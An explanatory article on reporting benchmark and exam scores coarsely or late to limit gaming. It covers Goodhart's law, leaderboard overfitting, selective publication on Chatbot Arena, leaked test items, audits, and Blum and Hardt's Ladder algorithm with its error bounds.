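# Coarse and Delayed Scores as a Defense Against Gaming

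## How scores are gamed and what coarse measurement changes

Coarse scoring means reporting a measurement in less detail than the evaluator has, such as a letter grade instead of a mark out of 100, a pass instead of a percentage, or a figure rounded to the nearest whole number. Delayed scoring means reporting a measurement later than the evaluator could. Schools, certifiers and hosts of machine-learning competitions use one or both, sometimes for convenience and sometimes to defend against optimizers, which are people, organizations or algorithms that act to raise a score. Optimizers can often raise a score without getting better at what it stands for, and releasing less detail, or releasing the score later, gives them less information to use.

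### Scores as stand-ins for quality

An evaluator can measure a person's height directly with a tape, but has to judge mathematical ability from performance on related tasks. The same is true of the reasoning ability of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Social scientists call a quantity that can't be measured directly a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the word to the capabilities of AI models. In *Measuring Up* (2011), the education researcher Daniel Koretz explains that school tests are very small samples of behavior from which testers estimate a student's mastery of a very large domain.

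Benchmarks, the standard tests of machine learning, follow the same logic. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the method as splitting the data into a training set and a test set, letting developers do whatever they like with the training set, and ranking their models on the test set. One well-known benchmark, MMLU, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and technology executives quote their models' results on it to shareholders.

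A small sample of questions can represent a whole subject fairly well when little depends on the result, because students who are good at one part of the subject tend to be good at the others. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) argues that high stakes weaken that link, because teachers and students then concentrate on the parts that the test contains.

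The general statement of this problem is Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces it to 1975 and to monetary policy. Central banks had adopted certain monetary measures as targets, and in most cases the relationship between the chosen measure and inflation then broke down. Goodhart (2006) repeats the original wording, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Education researchers more often cite Campbell's law, which is that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more it attracts corruption and distorts the process it monitors.

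The collapse varies in severity. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. A student who spends a free evening practicing exam tricks illustrates the weak form, while one who skips class to practice them is closer to the strong form.

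### Gaming and improvement

People who know how they will be judged change their behavior, sometimes in ways the evaluator wants. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use the example of a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, which leads applicants to contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the company has caused improvement. If skill leads people to contribute but contributing doesn't build skill, applicants have raised their scores without becoming better engineers, which is gaming. The observable behavior is the same in both cases, and the difference is whether it causes the quality the company is looking for.

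Miller and colleagues turn this into a formula. Write Y for true quality and f for the scoring rule. The improvement that the rule produces is

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y],

where E denotes the average over the population. A positive value counts as improvement, and zero or less counts as gaming. That is a generous standard, since a rule under which scores climbed by twenty points and skill by one would pass it. Research on schools uses a stricter idea, score inflation, which Koretz and Béguin define as a gain in scores larger than the gain in mastery would warrant. The stricter idea is the more useful one for judging a defense, because most real preparation for a test mixes learning with tricks. Gaming, then, is raising a score without a *matching* improvement in the quality it is meant to measure.

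Gaming in this sense need not involve breaking any rules. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes parents who learn that a school's admission formula counts the books in a household, a good statistical predictor of success at school, and who fill the attic with books nobody will read. Gaming doesn't always involve a trick, either. If a teacher drops the topics that never appear on the exam and spends the time on those that do, students really do get better at the tested topics, but their total score misleads anyone who reads it as a measure of the whole subject. Koretz's practical test for inflation, given in an interview with Education Week (2008), is whether performance improves on familiar kinds of questions but not on unfamiliar ones.

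### The feedback channel

Optimizers game scores in two ways, which call for different defenses. One is the feedback channel, where the optimizer uses earlier scores to choose what to try next.

Suppose a benchmark has 4,000 questions and a developer's model answers 2,800 of them correctly, or 70.0%. The developer makes a small random change to the model. The new version gets 30 questions right that the old one got wrong, and 26 wrong that the old one got right, so its score rises to 70.1%. On 4,000 fresh questions, the change would be as likely to lose four correct answers as to gain four. But because the score went up, the developer keeps the change and makes another random one on top of it, discarding any that lower the score. After a few hundred rounds, the score has climbed because the remaining changes suit these particular 4,000 questions, but the model is no better in general.

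The developer in this example never sees an answer. The questions form a holdout set, a set of test items whose answers the evaluator hides from those under evaluation. Hiding them prevents copying, but each reported score still carries a little information about them. Each new version of the model is an adaptive submission, one that the developer chose in light of earlier scores on the same test. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, write the dependence as

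f_t = A(f_1, R_1, …, f_{t−1}, R_{t−1}),

where f_t is the submission in round t, R_t is the result that the evaluator reports for it, and A is whatever procedure the developer follows, from careful thought to coin-flipping. The outcome is overfitting to the test: scoring better on a reused test than on fresh items of the same kind.

Ordinary statistics does not directly protect against this, because the usual formulas for how far a test score may stray from true performance assume that the models being tested do not depend on the test items. That assumption fails once developers choose models by their scores. Allouah and Duchi (2026) stress in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that it fails even when the test stays secret and no model has trained on any of it. In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Hardt compares the situation to a cartoon in which scientists test one color of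 jelly bean after another for a link with acne until one color shows a link by chance.

People can game a score without meaning to deceive anyone. A machine-learning textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), describes a feedback loop between practitioner and test set that arises from normal work. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (Kooklan, 2026) documents an entry in a contest on reading muscle ultrasound images, which received a public score on 103 images. Kooklan used those scores to set many of the entry's constants by hand, including a correction of 1.2 degrees to its angle readings and small multipliers on length for particular scanner layouts. The organizer allowed this as long as nobody tuned individual images. Some of the constants may have corrected real errors and others may have fitted chance features of the 103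 images, but there is no way to tell which from the public score alone.

*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) says that by 2024 the organizers of the ARC Prize, an AI reasoning contest, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and that they acknowledged the risk of giving so much feedback. Even one round of selection can bias a result. Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of answers, let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that every version's score contains some luck, so the version with the top score tends to be lucky as well as good.

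### The reward channel

In the reward channel, the optimizer inflates the score because higher scores bring more reward. It can do this without seeing any earlier scores, as long as it knows the scoring rule.

Suppose a student is taking an exam marked out of 100, and a scholarship pays $20 for every point. A booklet of test tricks costs $50 and adds four points without teaching any of the subject. Those points are worth $80, so the student buys it, as would a classmate with any other mark if the booklet also added four points for them. Koretz and Béguin quote a trick from a real booklet for a tenth-grade exam in Massachusetts. Because the exam's triangle problems usually have whole-number answers, students can memorize the side ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 instead of using the Pythagorean theorem. Another standard trick is to eliminate the implausible options in a multiple-choice question without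 solving it.

Developers of AI models face a similar calculation, with more money at stake. A high leaderboard rank brings market position, investment and the attention of regulators, as Truong, Wang and colleagues note in *Strategic Evaluation*. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) also points to a correlation between rank and commercial adoption. A developer who responds by training on a benchmark's own datasets is using the reward channel in its simplest form.

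The two channels, reward and feedback, often occur together, since a developer who wants the reward will also use feedback to find out how to get it. But each can occur alone. The student who sits the exam once has only the reward, and a researcher who tunes a model on a public test set out of curiosity has, in the simplest case, only feedback.

### Bands, cut-offs and delay

An evaluator can coarsen a score by bucketing it, which means reporting only which of several bands, or grades, it falls in. Thresholding is bucketing with two bands, so the evaluator reports only whether the score reaches a cut-off. Rounding is bucketing with many narrow bands of equal width. All three involve pooling, which means giving different performances the same reported result. A delayed score can be as precise as the evaluator likes, but it arrives too late to guide some or all of the optimizer's choices.

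Rounding and delay work mainly by limiting the feedback developers get. If the leaderboard in the earlier example showed whole percentages, the developer would see 70% both before and after the random change and would have no reason to keep it. Starting from 2,800 correct answers, the model would need 20 more for the display to move to 71%. Kaggle, a company that hosts many machine-learning competitions, limits how often participants may resubmit and, to a lesser degree, the precision of the scores they see. It also delays some scores. Part of the holdout set produces public scores during the competition, and the rest produces a private ranking that participants see only after the close. In the ultrasound contest, the private part held 206 images. Participants cannot tune an entry to a score they have not seen, but this protection would end if the evaluator reused the same images the next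 year.

None of this does much to change the student's incentive. A scholarship that arrives in August instead of June still pays $20 a point, and the booklet is still worth buying when scores are rounded to the nearest mark. Wider bands and cut-offs do affect the incentive, because they change how much the next point is worth.

If the scholarship pays nothing below 60 and $1,000 from 60 up, a student heading for 80 no longer needs the booklet, and a student heading for 40 would still fail with 44. A student heading for 57 would pass with 61, and so would pay up to $1,000 for the booklet. Hardt and colleagues use the same logic in a general model where rejection is worth −1 to the applicant and acceptance +1. The applicant changes only if the change turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2, the difference between the outcomes. Several bands work like several cut-offs. If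 there is a band edge every ten marks and each edge crossed earns $200, students who can foresee their marks buy the booklet when they are within four marks below an edge. If marks are evenly spread, four students in ten buy it instead of all of them, but each buyer gains $200 instead of the $80 available under the old rule. This kind of gaming produces bunching, an excess of reported scores just above a cut-off.

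Wide bands also reduce feedback, since a developer learns very little from a "pass" or "fail" on each attempt. Some coarse scores therefore reduce both the incentive to game and the feedback that helps a developer do it, but their effect depends on where in the calculation the coarsening takes place. According to *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026), GSO, a benchmark for AI systems that speed up existing software, counts each proposed change as a success or a failure and reports the percentage of successes. A change that far exceeds the required standard earns no more than one that just reaches it, but the overall percentage still rises with every additional success.

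### Keeping a fine score and publishing a coarse one

An evaluator can use different versions of a score for measuring, publishing and rewarding, so publishing a coarse score doesn't require discarding the detail. *The FrontierOR Challenge* (2026), a contest in algorithm design, ranks teams by unrounded scores but displays the scores to four decimal places. This is a weak defense against gaming because two teams with the same displayed score still appear in order. The ranking can therefore reveal a difference that the rounding removed, and a gain too small to display can still raise a team's rank.

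Some leaderboards withhold more information. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes one for AI agents working on open mathematical problems. The public sees only each agent's best result, while the organizers keep every personal best on file. An agent can take first place only by beating the leader by a set margin. Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a rule for competition leaderboards, likewise reports a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best.

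Any such scheme gives up resolution, the smallest difference in quality that the reported score can show. The number of decimal places is a poor guide to resolution. On a 4,000-question test, the luck of which questions the evaluator drew typically moves a score near 70% by about 0.7 percentage points in either direction, so the fourth and fifth decimals of a leaderboard score carry almost no information about quality, and an evaluator can remove them with little loss. Letter grades, however, can hide meaningful differences. An employer looking at two applicants with a B cannot tell which of them nearly had an A. The optimizer also loses useful feedback, because a score too coarse to show a lucky fluctuation is also too coarse to show a small real gain. Within a band, the score stops rewarding small gains from honest learning as well as those from tricks.

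Whether to coarsen or delay a score therefore depends on how much gaming the change prevents, not counting gaming that only moves toward the cut-offs. It also depends on what information the change hides from people who rely on the score, including those trying to improve.

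## Deciding whether coarser scores could help

Before coarsening a score, an evaluator should find out who the optimizer is, whether it relies on feedback or on reward, how much it can change the score, and who uses the detail that would be lost. The answers may point to a different remedy, such as new questions or an audit.

### Diagnosing the problem

Two thought experiments help identify the channel. If the optimizer would behave differently if it saw no score until it had finished, it is using feedback. If it would behave differently if a higher score brought no extra reward, it is responding to reward. An optimizer can do both. If only reward matters, delaying the score will do little to stop the gaming.

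How far luck alone can move a score depends on the number of attempts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives the expected inflation from publishing the best of K results as

E[max(Z_1, …, Z_K)] · σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one score and each Z is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. For 27 attempts the first factor is about 2.0. On a 4,000-question test, where luck moves a score near 70% by about 0.7 points, the best of 27 equally good models would therefore score about 1.4 points too high on average.

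That figure is too large for 27 versions of the same model, because they tend to get the same questions right and so share much of their luck. If their scores have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026) estimated this correlation for variants of one small language model in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* They got 0.46 when they treated the individual questions as the source of luck and 0.92 when they treated the choice of MMLU subjects as the source. The inflation then falls to about 1.0 and 0.4 points, respectively. Either amount is harmless if the leading models are three points apart, but it could decide the ranking if they are 0.2 points apart. Deliberate methods that combine feedback from many submissions, such as Blum and Hardt's boosting attack, can move a score further.

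The people who use a score need different amounts of detail. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) distinguish engineers looking for errors, buyers choosing a model, regulators deciding whether a system is ready for use, and researchers studying what it can do. A regulator may need only a pass or a fail. Engineers are the hard case because they need much more detail and are often also the people optimizing for the score.

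### Three tests for gaming

The most direct test is to compare performance on reused items with performance on fresh ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the difference in error rates into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

Here S is the old test, S′ is the new one, D and D′ are the populations their items were drawn from, and L is the model's error rate on each. L_S − L_D is overfitting to the old test, L_D − L_D′ is the difference in difficulty between the two populations, and L_D′ − L_S′ is chance variation in which new items the evaluator drew. A large new test reduces the chance variation. The difference in difficulty is harder to remove unless the old and new items come from a random split of a single pool.

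Fresh items also fail to expose tricks that work equally well on old and new items. A student who has memorized the 3:4:5 triangle will do just as well on next year's exam if the same people write it in the same style. Koretz's check for score inflation therefore uses unfamiliar kinds of questions, not just new ones.

Where a score has a cut-off, the evaluator can look for bunching just above it. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and about 50 candidates receive each mark between 50 and 70, except that only 20 receive 58, only 20 receive 59, and 80 receive each of 60 and 61. The shortfall of 60 candidates just below the pass mark matches the excess just above it, which suggests that about 60 people passed who would otherwise have failed. The pattern doesn't show whether they used tricks, studied harder, or were given extra marks by a lenient examiner. The check also misses gaming that raises everybody's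 mark by the same amount, because that shifts the whole distribution without creating bunching. It requires the original marks, so an evaluator who keeps only passes and fails cannot run it.

The remaining test is to compare the score with an independent measure of the same quality, preferably one that nobody has a reason to game. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an experiment of this type, in which researchers trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but raised the share that came from Chatbot Arena from nothing to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena, the organization that runs the site, objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so it cannot show what would happen in live voting. It can be true both that the gain was specific to one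 style of question and that its effect on the live ranking remains unknown.

An independent measure may disagree with a score because it measures something else, or agree because the same preparation inflates both. Agreement between rankings is particularly weak evidence. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.76 between its private tests and Chatbot Arena. But if every developer inflated its score by ten points, the correlation would not change. Comparing the gains on both measures over time is more informative.

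### How much reuse has inflated scores

Two large studies from 2019 found much less overfitting than theory had led people to fear. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which researchers had reused for almost a decade. They took 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10 from the original sources and followed the original labeling instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

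The pattern across models suggests that this is not overfitting. If later models scored higher because they were tuned to the old images, a gain of one point on the old test should have come with a gain of less than one point on the new test. Instead, it came with a gain of about 1.1 points on ImageNet and 1.7 on CIFAR-10, and the order of the models hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder. They knew what share of paid workers had said that each candidate photograph showed its intended category. When they built a test from the photographs with the highest shares, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. When they matched the original test's shares as closely as they could, it was 11.8 points lower. The choice of which correctly labeled photographs to include moved accuracy by about 14 points, so a drop on fresh items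 doesn't by itself prove gaming. The researchers couldn't rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by a similar amount.

The Kaggle study avoids the problem of differing difficulty, because Kaggle usually draws its public and private test items at random from one pool. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In most of the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, the average difference was within two points of zero, and it was negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps, but their test sets were very small or their splits weren't properly random. One drew all its test data from seven people, and another had a public test set of 90 items. A contest on predicting insurance purchases attracted over 24,000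 submissions, yet among the top tenth, public scores were only about one point higher than private ones. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a tentative rule of at least 10,000 test items to protect against overfitting.

They also question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes machine learning more reliable. Their data can't settle that, because Kaggle already had defenses. Participants knew that a private ranking they couldn't see would decide the prizes, so they had good reason not to chase the public score. The study is good evidence that ordinary work under those rules causes little overfitting, but weaker evidence about leaderboards that lack such rules.

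A small average effect can still change who wins. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports one entrant's scores from a Kaggle contest. The entrant's best private score, 0.860, came from a submission that scored 0.844 in public, while the submission with the best public score, 0.856, was among the entrant's worst in private. Such reversals don't prove overfitting, since chance can easily reorder submissions with scores this close.

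In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how much such tuning inflates results. They trained 36,000 models, covering eight designs on each of five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and picked the best by its score on either the test set or separate validation data. Picking by the test score always inflated the average result, by less than 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by as much as 2.8 points for one model on a small language benchmark. In 35 of the 40 pairings of design and benchmark, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

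When every model had this advantage, the ranking barely changed and the winner stayed the same on all five benchmarks. However, 18 of the 40 models overtook a competitor when only one model at a time had it. Fregonara and colleagues chose the settings at random rather than using earlier scores to guide their choices, so their results may understate what a determined developer could achieve. Allouah and Duchi add that reassuring results from leaderboards with a single ranking may not apply to those with several criteria.

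### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, some developers had many more attempts than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* draws on about two million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 providers, between January 2024 and April 2025. Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and the researchers counted ten from Google over the first three months of 2025. They found none from academic labs.

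To see how much extra attempts help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between those. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

Arena disputes the importance of these results because the identical copies' margins of error overlap, which makes the 17-point difference ordinary noise. Arena is right about the noise, but selective publication works by choosing among noisy scores.

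The size of the benefit is less certain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena replies that such figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive. Even that modest gain would be enough to pass two or three models where four fall within a 17-point range.

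Later work suggests that many differences in rank mean little even without private testing. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on a different board, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing. One of the three remaining leads would also be unconvincing if the developer had secretly tried three or more variants. Such a board could group neighboring models into bands and lose very little real information.

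Bands would not stop selective publication, though. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of scoring one band too high by luck. With 27 independent attempts, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9²⁷, or about 94%. The true figure would be lower because chance errors are correlated across variants of one model, but the developer would still gain from extra attempts.

A better remedy is to make developers report every attempt. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that Arena publish all results permanently and set a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time. Arena itself plans to label a score "provisional" if the developer tested more than ten models in parallel, and to keep the label until 2,000 new votes come in after release. This delay suits the problem because the new votes are independent of the luck that made the developer choose that variant.

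Mandatory reporting leaves one loophole, because developers can still publish several near-identical models and let the luckiest take the top spot. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking each developer to rank its own models in advance. If the votes contradict the developer's order, every model involved receives the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer submits two copies, A and B, and ranks A first. If B gets lucky and outscores A, both receive A's score, so the developer gains nothing from B's luck.

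### Leaked items and badly chosen tests

Coarse scores don't help once the test items have leaked, because a model that has memorized the answers will get a "pass" as easily as it would get 95%. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration in which a fairly small Llama model, with 13 billion parameters, matched the much stronger GPT-4 on benchmarks such as MMLU after training tailored to them. Outsiders also can't easily tell what a developer has trained on. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and agreed only verbally not to train on it.

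The remedy for leaked items is new ones. Liang and colleagues generate a fresh test every six months from recently posted scientific papers, asking models to put shuffled sentences back in order, fill gaps, or choose the passage that comes next. They use each test once and then publish it, so that others can check the results. To estimate how much a public benchmark flatters a model, they compare its public score P with its score F on a fresh test in the same field:

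2(P − F) / (P + F).

A model that scores 80% on the public benchmark and 60% on the fresh test gets 0.29. That value alone proves little, because the fresh questions may be harder, as the new ImageNet photographs were. It becomes suspicious if similar models get about 0.10 on the same two tests.

Coarsening is equally useless when the test measures the wrong thing. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, which found that more than half had a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or none. Nearly half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to. If a test of "reasoning" mostly rewards recall, developers have the same reason to improve recall whether the results are reported as exact scores or letter grades. The evaluator has to define the quality the test should measure, write a test for it, and check the results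 against other evidence.

### When audits deter gaming

Some gaming consists of false claims that an evaluator can check. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, model a lender who scores applicants on income, a credential and self-reported assets. An applicant's payoff is 1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection and −1 for getting caught in a lie. A rejected applicant can reach the required score by earning the credential (which reduces the payoff by 0.6), inflating income (0.3) or overstating assets (0.2).

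Getting caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than acceptance would. If the lender catches 5% of false claims, lying therefore carries an expected penalty of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. Overstating assets then costs 0.3 in total, and the applicant lies. If the lender catches 40%, the expected penalty is 0.8, the total cost of the lie rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead. In general, an audit deters a lie when

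pΔ ≥ D,

where p is the chance of detection, Δ is the difference between acceptance and getting caught, and D is how much the applicant saves by lying instead of taking the best honest option. For the asset claim D is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so a detection rate of 20% is enough.

Auditing more than that costs more money and leads to more false accusations against honest applicants, so Ebrahimi and Franceschetti recommend the lowest level of auditing that deters gaming. That level depends on the applicant's alternatives to gaming. If the credential cost more than acceptance was worth, the honest option would be to accept rejection. D would then rise to 0.8 and the required detection rate to 40%, and applicants deterred by the audit would give up rather than improve.

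The main advantage of an effective audit over coarsening is that the evaluator can keep using a detailed score. But an audit works only if there is a violation to find, and buying a booklet of exam tricks breaks no rule. An auditor may also need access to a developer's training data to detect that it trained on leaked questions.

### Matching the response to the diagnosis

| Diagnosis | Rounding, bands, delay or none | Other remedies |
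|---|---|---|
| Developers tune their models to small changes in a reused test score | Rounding, or delay until the contest closes | A larger holdout set |
| Every extra point pays, and many people use tricks to gain a few | Bands, with a check for bunching | A test with less predictable questions |
| Luck decides the order of close competitors | Bands | More test items |
| Developers publish the best of many private results | Delay until new results arrive | Mandatory reporting of all attempts |
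| Test items have leaked | None | New items |
| The test measures the wrong thing | None | A new test, checked against other evidence |
| People make false claims that the evaluator can check | None | Audits |

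## Limiting what repeated submissions reveal

A developer can climb a leaderboard without building a model by submitting random guesses and combining the ones that happen to score well. Blum and Hardt call this the boosting attack and use it to test rules for reporting scores. Rounding the scores does little to stop it. A rule that withholds most scores works much better, although it also has weaknesses.

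### The boosting attack

Suppose a test has n items, each with a hidden label of 0 or 1, and the leaderboard reports the share of labels that a submission gets right. The attack has four steps:

1. Write k lists of n labels, choosing every label by a coin flip.
2. Submit each list and note its score.
3. Discard the lists that score 50% or less.
4. For each item, take the label that most of the remaining lists give it, and submit the result.

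On a test with 4,000 items, a random list gets half the labels right on average, and its score typically differs from 50% by about 0.8 percentage points. The lists that beat 50% do so by about 0.6 points on average, so a label from one of them is right about 50.6% of the time. A majority vote among these lists combines their small advantages. With 400 submissions, about 200 lists beat 50%, and their majority gets about 57% of the labels right. With 1,600 submissions, it gets about 64%. On fresh items the same procedure gets 50% on average, because the scores contain no information about those items.

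The gain grows like √(k/n). A surviving list's advantage is proportional to 1/√n, because luck moves a score less on a longer test. When m lists vote, their combined advantage grows like m but the random variation in the vote count grows only like √m, so voting multiplies a single list's advantage by something proportional to √m. About half of the k lists survive, so m is about k/2 and the gain is proportional to √k times 1/√n. For the version above, the gain is roughly 0.23√(k/n) as long as it stays small. Quadrupling the number of submissions therefore doubles the gain, and quadrupling the length of the test halves it. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) gives a full proof of this growth rate for k up to n.

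### Why rounding is a weak defense

Rounding to whole percentages would have stopped the developer whose random change moved a model from 70.0% to 70.1%. It doesn't stop the boosting attack. Two random lists disagree on about half their labels, so their scores differ by much more than 0.1 points. Blum and Hardt show that the attack keeps its √(k/n) growth as long as the reported scores are within 1/√n of the exact ones. Kaggle rounded scores to 0.00001 at the time, which was fine enough for the attack to work on any test with up to ten billion items.

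With 4,000 items, 1/√n is about 1.6 points, so even whole percentages are too fine. A random list needs at least 50.5% to appear as 51%, and about a quarter of lists score that high. An attacker who keeps only those lists has fewer votes, but they are more accurate on average. After 400 submissions, their majority vote is about 58% accurate, slightly better than the 57% that the simple version of the attack achieves with exact scores.

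Rounding scores to the nearest five points would defeat this version of the attack, since nearly every random list would appear as 50%. But suppose the attacker already has a list that scores close to 52.5%, where the displayed score changes from 50% to 55%. The attacker can alter some of its labels at random and see which alterations change the displayed score. Rounding limits how much each reply can reveal, but the attacker still gets a new reply to every submission.

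### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder limits the number of informative replies instead. It uses error rates, so lower is better. Below, R_S(f_t) is the error rate of submission f_t on the holdout set, R_t is the result the leaderboard reports in round t, and [x]_η is x rounded to the nearest multiple of a step η.

1. Choose a step η > 0 and set R_0 = ∞.
2. In each round t, receive f_t and compute R_S(f_t).
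3. If R_S(f_t) < R_{t−1} − η, set R_t = [R_S(f_t)]_η.
4. Otherwise, set R_t = R_{t−1}.
5. Report R_t.

Because R_0 is infinite, the first submission always gets a score. After that, a team sees a new number only when it beats its own reported best by more than the step. Suppose the step is 0.01 and the reported best is 0.30. Submissions with error rates of 0.294 and 0.60 both get the reply 0.30, while one with an error rate of 0.286 gets the reply 0.29. The team can't tell a submission that almost improved enough from one that did much worse, which makes it harder to find out what went wrong.

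Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, points out that rounding already creates a margin, because a new result must be about half a step better than the reported one before the display can change. An organizer could therefore simplify the rule by dropping the margin in line 3 and showing each team its best score so far, rounded to the step.

The Ladder's guarantee covers less than an ordinary leaderboard tries to deliver. Blum and Hardt define leaderboard error as

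max_{t≤k} | min_{i≤t} R_D(f_i) − R_t |,

where R_D(f_i) is the true error rate of submission f_i in the population that the test items came from. The reported number has to stay close to the true error rate of the best submission so far, but nobody gets an accurate estimate for every submission. This concession is what makes the problem manageable. Under a standard assumption in the theory of computation, no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² adaptive submissions one by one.

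### Counting the possible histories

Each submission may depend on the test items through earlier results, and the proof has to account for this. Blum and Hardt remove the dependence by listing every submission a developer could make.

Suppose the developer follows a definite procedure. The first submission is the same whatever the test contains, and each later submission depends only on the results reported before it. If the leaderboard had three possible replies, there would be one possible first submission, at most three possible second submissions and at most nine possible third ones. This tree of possible submissions is fixed before the evaluator draws any test items, so ordinary statistics applies to every submission in it. The argument also holds if the developer flips coins, because it works for each possible sequence of flips.

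If the tree contains N submissions, then with probability at least 1 − δ the test error rate of every one of them is within

ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

of its true error rate. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state the result in this general form. N appears inside a logarithm, so the bound depends on how many bits it takes to write down a history of replies.

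An ordinary leaderboard gives a new reply in every round, so the number of bits grows in proportion to k. Under the Ladder, the reported error rate can only fall, and each fall after the first is at least one step, so there can be only about 1/η of them. To describe a history, it is enough to list the rounds in which the number fell and the new value each time. Blum and Hardt show that this takes at most

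(1/η + 2) · log₂(4k/η)

bits, in which k appears only inside the logarithm.

Choosing the step involves a trade-off. A smaller step makes the reported number more precise but allows more falls, and therefore more histories. Ignoring constants, the sampling error is √(log(kn)/(ηn)), and the step adds a further η. The two are equal when η³ = log(kn)/n, so the best total error is of order

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

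No rule can achieve an error below order (log(k)/n)^(1/2), even if the developer chooses all k submissions before seeing any results. The proof uses k submissions, of which one does very slightly better than chance and the rest guess at random. If that one's advantage is too small, n test items are not enough to identify it.

The gap between the bounds matters most to an organizer who wants precise scores. Halving the error takes about eight times as many test items under the Ladder's bound and four times as many under the lower bound. The number of submissions affects the required test size much less, because both bounds contain only its logarithm. Allouah and Duchi, whose Frontier Ladder extends the method to several criteria, note that for a fixed accuracy the Ladder needs a test of the same order of size as if all submissions were chosen in advance.

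### A worked example

Suppose a test has 100,000 items, a developer makes 1,000 submissions, and the organizer accepts a 5% chance that the bound fails. If the developer had chosen all the submissions in advance, N would be 1,000 and the formula would limit the error to 0.7 percentage points. The bound is much larger when the developer adapts submissions to earlier scores.

| Reporting rule | ln N | Sampling error | Added by rounding or step | Total bound |
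|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every score, rounded to 0.00001 | 11,501 | 0.240 | 0.000005 | 0.24 |
| Every score, rounded to 0.05 | 3,042 | 0.123 | 0.025 | 0.15 |
| Ladder with step 0.05 | 248 | 0.036 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

In the first row, a score with five decimals gives the exact number of correct answers. Each of the 999 results before the last submission therefore has 100,001 possible values, so N is about 100,001⁹⁹⁹. In the second row, each result has 21 possible values, so N is about 21⁹⁹⁹. For the Ladder, the encoding takes at most 22 × log₂(80,000), or about 358 bits, so N is at most about 2³⁵⁸.

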